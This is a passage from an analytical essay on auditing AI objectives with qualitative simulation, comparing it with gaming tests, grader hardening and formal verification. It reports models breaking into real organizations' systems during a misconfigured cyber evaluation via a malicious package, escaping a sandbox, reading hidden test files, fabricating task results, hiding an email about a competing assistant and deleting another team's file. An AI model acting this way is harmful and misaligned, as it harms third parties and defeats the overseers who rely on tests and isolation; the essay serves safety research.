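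Another objection is that a very capable AI will find causal routes to its goal that its designers did not have in mind. A simulator follows every route in the model, but a constraint that looks harmless can rule out routes that the modeler omitted. If a modeler expresses "happier people smile more" as M+(happiness, smiles), then smiles depend only on happiness, and the simulator will prove that the AI cannot produce more smiles without more happiness. The model therefore rules out the tiny molecular faces, which is worse than omitting them. Forbus's weaker relation, qualitative proportionality, lets smiles depend on other things too, but the same problem returns once the program applies the closed-world assumption that the model includes every influence.

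Yudkowsky also objects that people use empathy to fill in parts of their picture of an AI. They assume that an AI that only answers questions needs no goals, because answering a question feels effortless to them. They overlook the work of gathering information, choosing ways to solve problems and improving the AI's own code. Modelers make the same mistake when they describe a component by what it is supposed to do. Brown and de Kleer's rule against putting function into structure partly guards against this by requiring a model of the question-answerer to include what the AI needs to work.

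Two of Yudkowsky's remaining objections are that concepts such as happiness have no natural boundary for the AI to discover, and that pursuing only some of the things people value can sacrifice the rest. Russell's observation about unconstrained variables also suggests the second. Both objections concern the designers' own standard, and a simulator can't resolve either. Yudkowsky also complains that the hard part of a clever proposal tends to be hidden in its second step. In an audit, the hard part is writing down what the AI can do, before the program starts.

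The most serious objection to a simulator is that a stronger mind would divide up the world differently. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to forbid an AI any effect on the world except through its answers. An AI could never obey this rule, because its hard drive spins as it thinks, and the drive's gravity moves objects outside the room by perhaps the width of a neutron. Chaotic processes can amplify such small disturbances into large ones. The person who proposed the rule never noticed the problem because they pictured effects as separate, noticeable events that the AI could choose not to cause.

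A qualitative model has the same weakness. The modeler chooses the variables and landmarks, and the program can add new landmarks but never a new kind of quantity. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. They might think of running river water over its surfaces, but would not recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution without knowing the facts that make it work. A simulator with an 11th-century library would list many combinations of water, wind and shade, but it could not list the air conditioner, because no combination of those parts makes one.

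A coarser model can avoid this objection. The 11th-century modeler could include the temperature of the house and allow it to change for unknown reasons. The list would then include "the house gets cooler," which covers the air conditioner. But this entry would not show how the house gets cooler or what the method does to the people inside. The modeler would also have to name every quantity that might matter, and people cannot name a quantity they have no concept of.

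Yudkowsky warns that trying to visualize all of an advanced agent's strategies is "exceptionally untrustworthy." A simulator partly addresses this problem by reducing how much people have to visualize. The modeler of Forbus's kitchen had to think of only 13 choices, not 244 states. But people still have to think of all the choices, and omitting one removes every plan that depends on it.

These are arguments, not experimental results, and nobody has measured how often a human-written model omits the option that an advanced AI would choose. Yudkowsky concedes that qualitative reasoning works well for boiling kettles and moving rocks over a few minutes, so his criticism doesn't rule out using a simulator to audit a narrow controller. It applies most strongly to an AI that can learn facts its designers don't know and act on them in the open world.

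### Restricting the AI to what the model covers

If designers cannot expand a model to include everything an AI might do, they can restrict what the AI can do until the model covers it. In terms of the inclusion condition, they shrink W instead of enlarging L. Arbital similarly recommends that an AI search only within conservative boundaries around approved policies, rather than the widest possible space minus a few forbidden parts. This approach is promising for a controller whose only output is the opening of a floodgate, because engineers know how a gate can affect a lake.

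Listing every possible behavior can work well for a game. As Arbital notes, even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can search the whole game too. But the machine playing the game is a physical object. If it could use its transistors as a radio and reach the internet, it could offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. A restriction therefore has to hold for the physical equipment and its surroundings, and including it as a rule in the model of the game doesn't ensure that it does.

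Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a real case of a mistaken boundary in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a secret. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the test environment knew this. In three incidents, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations.

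In one test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach a fictional company by uploading a malicious package to the public repository where most Python software is published. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used the firm's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

The incident shows how an audit with a qualitative simulator would have gone wrong, though it is not a test of the method, since no one had audited the objective that way. A model of the exercise as its designers understood it would have included the fictional company but no real ones. A simulator might have listed the plan of publishing a malicious package, and might even have ranked it highly. But the list would still have shown no harm to anyone outside the exercise, because the model did not represent anyone outside it.

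In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident and changed the explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It now concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real and were willing to cause harm to complete their task. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection therefore explains how the models could reach real systems, but only partly why they attacked them. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

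Isolation can also fail because the AI breaks it. The July report describes a case that OpenAI, another AI developer, had disclosed nine days earlier. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Not every incident from this period involved a mistaken boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for the tests in which the model took unauthorized actions.

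A designer who relies on restriction therefore has to check the barrier on the real system. Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet before a test begins is one measure that could have helped. The audit's model should also treat the barrier as a part that can fail. But this brings back the original difficulty, because listing what happens after the barrier fails requires a model of everything on the other side.

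### Treating the list as a lower bound

A less ambitious use of the list survives even when the model is incomplete. Suppose an auditor finds an entry π₀ that outranks the intended policy π₁ and confirms that the AI could really bring it about. Then

the highest score in Π_M ≥ E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁].

Options that the model omits cannot make π₁ the highest-scoring option, so the auditor has proved that an AI that maximizes the objective over all its options will not choose the intended policy. The AI may not choose π₀ either, because an omitted option may score higher, and that option could be better or worse for people. The proof is still enough reason to send the objective back to its designers.

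A list without bad entries doesn't rule out bad behaviors that the model omits. For an auditor, a model that is too specific is therefore at least as risky as one that is too general to be informative, which was Sacks and Doyle's criticism of qualitative models.

An auditor has to compare a bad entry with the real system before counting it in the lower bound. Finding exact numbers that fit the model is not enough, because the model may also omit something that prevents the harm. For example, if a boiler model leaves out the relief valve, the list will include an explosion and realistic numbers will reproduce it, although in the real boiler the valve opens first.

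As in diagnosis, designers can also discover that their model is incomplete by letting the AI act in a closed setting and looking for events that match no entry on the list. An example would be a connection to a public address during a test that is supposed to have no internet access. This search can take a lot of work. When Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. A second scan, in which Claude read the flagged records, found the four known incidents and no others as serious. The method detects an omission only after the AI has made use of it, so it works best where the first use can do little harm.

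## Comparison with the testing and proof now used on AI systems

AI developers rarely have a model of everything their systems could do, so most test for unintended solutions by giving an AI a task and watching how it earns its score. A smaller group of researchers uses methods closely related to qualitative simulation to try to prove that a system cannot misbehave.

### Tests that watch for gaming

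The eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built each give a model a way to game its task:

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Sales | The model is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and reaches it by recording an invalid sale |
| Data entry | One task file is empty, and the model invents an answer that passes a loose format check |
| Coding, with easy and hard problems | One test expects a wrong output, and the model's program passes it anyway |
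| Customer service | The model leaves out the link for rating its work more often with a rude customer than with a friendly one |
| Email assistant | The model hides an email about a better email assistant more often than a similar email about another product |
| Multiple choice, in two versions | The model picks a wrong answer, or a misaligned action, after learning that it will score highly |

Grok 4 gamed these tasks most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. To see how training affects gaming, the researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after training on reasoning problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The trained model gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding and data-entry settings and 43% in the others. Letting a model reason for longer also raised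 the rate slightly, though the effect varied between settings.

When the researchers told models to skip any task they could not solve, gaming in the data-entry setting fell below 3% for every model except Grok, which dropped to 7%. Telling models not to use the specific exploit lowered the overall gaming rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues caution that designers of real systems would not know every exploit, so they could not forbid them all.

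If an audit found exploits in advance, designers could name them in a warning to the AI, and there is some evidence that this would help. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) uses 89 tasks that an AI performs by typing commands into a computer. Each task's solution and tests are in a folder the AI can open, and a monitor records any access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs without a warning and 15.9% with a general warning against unintended solutions. The rate fell to 5.7% when the warning mentioned an information leak, and to zero when it named solution and test files.

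Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, opened the files in 47.7% of runs without a warning, 59.8% with the general warning, and 16.3% even when the instructions forbade reading that folder. A specific prohibition can also fail to cover a similar action. In one run, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 noted that the instructions forbade reading the files but not running them.

Newer models vary just as widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's own tests, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rates included 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one failure it describes, an agent that was supposed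 to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

### What a clean test leaves open

When an agent cheats in a test, it proves that an unintended solution exists by carrying it out. When it doesn't cheat, the solution may still exist. A qualitative list has the reverse strengths, as long as the real system fits the model:

| Method | If it turns up a bad behavior | If it turns up none |
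|---|---|---|
| Test | This AI can and does behave that way | The AI may still do so in other runs or conditions |
| Qualitative list | The behavior may be real or spurious | No system that fits the model can behave that way |

Roth and colleagues call their test "sound but not complete" because every access it records is genuine, but the monitor misses any cheating that doesn't involve the folder. Their rates are therefore lower bounds. Most researchers in qualitative simulation would apply the same phrase to QSIM for the opposite reason, which is that its list covers every real behavior but may include false ones.

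A test can miss a rare behavior by chance. Suppose an agent takes a harmful shortcut once in every 1,000 runs. A test that runs 25 scenarios five times each has 125 runs and an 88% chance of missing the shortcut. If customers then use the agent a million times, it will take the shortcut about 1,000 times.

More runs won't help if the test conditions differ from those in which people use the AI. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A clean test of a single agent is therefore weak evidence of how a team of them would behave.

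A low rate of gaming on one kind of task is also weak evidence of a low rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other tests of gaming. Each model gamed at least 78% of the tasks in one test, where passing requires writing code to satisfy tests that contradict the instructions, and at most 2% in the other. GLM-5.2 gamed more than the other three in the folder test but less on the contradictory tasks.

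Testing still has a great advantage over listing because nobody has to write a model of the AI's surroundings. The AI acts in real software and can find routes its testers did not know about. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, which were meant to measure what models can do.

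### Searching for loopholes before training

Some recent research comes closer to an audit, because it examines the objective before anyone trains an AI on it. For many computer tasks, the objective is a grading program that inspects the result. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to find ways of passing such programs without doing the task. The models found ways to do this for 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. They also did so for 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark.

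Zeng and colleagues then automated the repairs. One AI reads the grading program's code and attacks it, and another proposes a repair. Further checks reject any repair that blocks honest solutions, and the cycle repeats. To test the repairs, they had stronger models attack 102 repaired tasks. Without help, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69.9% of its attempts before the repairs and 12.1% afterwards. When it could read the grading program, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 63.1%.

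The process stops when the attacking AI fails to find another exploit or the budget runs out, so it doesn't prove that the grading program is safe. The 63.1% shows how much can remain. The process may have found some of those exploits but been unable to repair them, and the weaker AI that did the searching may have been unable to find others. Missing exploits in this way would be another case of Arbital's problem, in which the system that chooses a policy searches more options than the one that checked the objective.

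An objective can also be another AI's judgment. Developers often use a language model to grade answers that no simple rule can check, and an AI trained on those grades may learn to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes an attempt to predict which of a judge's weaknesses an AI will exploit. Before training, the researchers measured how often the judge wrongly accepted each type of bad answer, and how often the untrained AI produced that type. In three of four runs where a rule blocked one type, they correctly predicted which type would dominate. Predictions based only on the judge's errors were correct in none of the four.

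Four runs are few, but the method that failed in all of them resembles a simulator's list, which ranks behaviors by score alone. Ranking by score can identify the best way to exploit an objective, but training may lead an AI to a lower-scoring exploit that is closer to its existing behavior. This is another reason to examine every entry that outranks the intended behavior.

### Proof for systems with switches

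Engineers who need a proof often work with hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches. A thermostat is one, and so is the U-tube, whose equations change when a tank bursts. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state such a system can reach. The program starts with all possible initial states, works out which states could follow a moment later, and enlarges the set wherever it can't calculate exactly. It changes equations whenever the set touches a switching point. If the finished set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe.

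Suppose a cauldron holds 6 buckets and has an automatic tap that should close at 4 buckets but may react up to half an hour late. The tap supplies at most 5 buckets an hour. If the program ignores the leak, it calculates that 2.5 more buckets could flow in before the tap closes. The total of 6.5 is more than the cauldron holds, so the program reports a possible flood.

Suppose the cauldron leaks at least 1.5 buckets an hour whenever it holds 4 or more. The water then rises by at most 3.5 buckets an hour, or 1.75 in half an hour, so the level never passes 5.75 and the alarm was false. The first calculation overapproximated the system's behavior, as QSIM's list does. Accounting for the leak removed the false alarm without excluding any real behavior.

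Programs can automate this kind of correction with a method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Divide the possible states into a finite number of regions, and connect two regions if the system might move from one to the other.
2. Look for a path to an unsafe region. If there is none, the system is safe.
3. If there is a path, check whether the detailed model can follow it. If so, the danger is real, at least in that model.
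4. If not, find where the path breaks down, split the region there, and start again.

The graph in step 1 is much like an envisionment. For the frictionless spring, splitting each state by whether the energy is below, equal to or above its starting value would remove the false behaviors in which the swings grow. The program would still have to identify energy as the right quantity to use.

Refinement may never finish, because no procedure can settle every reachability question about hybrid systems. The method also usually requires more numerical information than QSIM and, unlike a qualitative list, requires someone to specify which states are unsafe.

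### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending proof to AI systems in general, an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. In this approach, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves either that the AI meets the specification in that world model or that its probability of failing to do so is below some limit.

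The world model has drawn the most serious objections. Critics argue that nobody has equations accurate enough to predict people, societies or living things, and that even perfect equations would need data about the present that nobody can collect. A model detailed enough to be realistic might also be too large to verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the approach among its research directions but says that such models "remain challenging to construct."

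Supporters can answer that a world model doesn't have to predict the exact outcome. It can allow a range of outcomes, as a QDE does, and the proof holds if the real outcome is always within that range. This is a good answer for a floodgate or a chemical reactor. For an AI that deals with people and software, a range wide enough to always include the real outcome may also include a disaster after every plan, as it did for the cauldron when the inflow was unknown. The verifier could then approve no plan at all.

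Since 2025, researchers have looked for ways to reduce the work of modeling. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn their world models from experience. For each detailed model, the agent would also build a simpler symbolic version that a program can analyze, and measure the error between the two. This research proposal draws on partial results and leaves a problem for audits, because an error measured on past experience may not reveal what happens when the AI tries something new.

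The specification can also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, found that automatic translations of plain-language rules are usually syntactically correct but often have the wrong meaning. For example, a rule against running the tap for more than an hour a day might become a formula that limits each use to an hour. The AI could then exceed the daily limit by closing the tap and reopening it at once, and it would still provably obey the formula.

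According to the survey, runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as it works, is the only approach with demonstrated use in real products. Its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. Monitoring may be enough to stop a forbidden command, but it can't show in advance that an objective rewards a harmful plan of individually acceptable steps.

### Language models as model writers

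Listing and guaranteed safe AI both require someone to write a model, and language models might do some of that work. Two recent studies tested language models on causal loop diagrams, which have arrows from each quantity to the quantities it influences. These diagrams lack the landmarks and transition rules of a QDE, but drawing one is a similar first step.

*BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) reports results for seven language models. When a text stated each cause and effect in simple sentences about made-up things, the models passed between 83% and 100% of 24 tests. When the models had to supply the relationships that experts consider essential to a real situation, four passed one of three tests and the other three passed none. Three tests are too few to give a precise pass rate, but the difference is large.

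Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* They removed the diagrams from 292 academic papers and asked models to reconstruct them from the text. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall, scored 0.853 for the validity of the links it drew but only 0.305 for recovering the links in the original diagrams, which is roughly like recovering 11 of the 37 links in an average diagram. Giving the models the names of all the variables didn't solve the problem.

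In an audit, missing links are more dangerous than unnecessary ones, which usually just lengthen the simulator's list. The language models in these studies left out many links and added few unnecessary ones. Newer models may do better, and the original diagrams only reflected their authors' views of what mattered.

Metcalf and Schoenberg advise users to describe the important variables, the likely feedback loops and the boundaries of the system in detail. A language model can then organize that description well, which saves work, but the user still has to think of everything the description should include. A language model could also suggest parts that the user forgot. This would reduce the risk of omission but would not show how much risk remained.

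Language models can also propose unintended solutions directly. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) gave three models a written description of a tic-tac-toe game that they could not expect to win by fair play. The description included the game's files and the commands for editing them. With no special instructions, every model chose a legal move. When the instructions said that the model always finds a creative way to win, 77.3% of responses proposed editing the files, such as to change the board.

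No game existed, so Malmqvist could not check whether the proposals would have worked. The description also listed the editing command, which practically pointed to the exploit. Still, the study shows that a language model can suggest ways to game an objective before anyone builds the system. A simulator or a test could then check the suggestions.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) applies a similar idea to regulations. Its models practice in simulated rule systems, and the researchers look for strategies that obey the rules while defeating their purpose. They identify these strategies by checking whether the models rediscover loopholes known from history or planted by the researchers. This is a sensible way to measure a search, but it doesn't measure how many unknown loopholes the search missed.

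### Which objectives suit listing

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In one, the objective itself is flawed, and the AI scores highly through behavior that the scoring rules allow. In the other, the objective may be reasonable, but the AI finds a bug or an omission in its environment. Listing is better suited to flawed objectives, because the bad behavior can follow from parts that the modeler already understands, while a bug that nobody knows about won't be in the model.

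Listing possible behaviors with qualitative simulation is best suited to objectives that depend on a few measurable quantities in a system that engineers understand well, such as the objectives of controllers for floodgates, boilers and water tanks. Their designers can say which quantities raise or lower the score, and the AI can act only through a few valves or switches. Reachability analysis is often a better choice when reliable numbers are available. Forbus argued that listing is more useful early in design.

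Qualitative simulation is poorly suited to rewards learned from human judgments. Developers train a neural network to predict which answers people will prefer, and there is no known rule for how its score rises or falls with a few named quantities. A simulator might list "the answer gets longer" or "the answer sounds more confident," but it couldn't predict whether either would raise or lower the score. Researchers can instead measure the scores of sample answers, as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* did with its judges.

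Open-ended computer tasks are also a poor fit, even when the objective is as simple as passing a set of tests. The AI can write new programs, install software and change files, so the possible actions are too varied for a short model. Zeng and colleagues found several independent exploits within single tasks, and blocking one often left others open. For these tasks, using a capable AI to search a well-isolated copy of the real environment is more likely to find an unintended solution than using a handwritten model.
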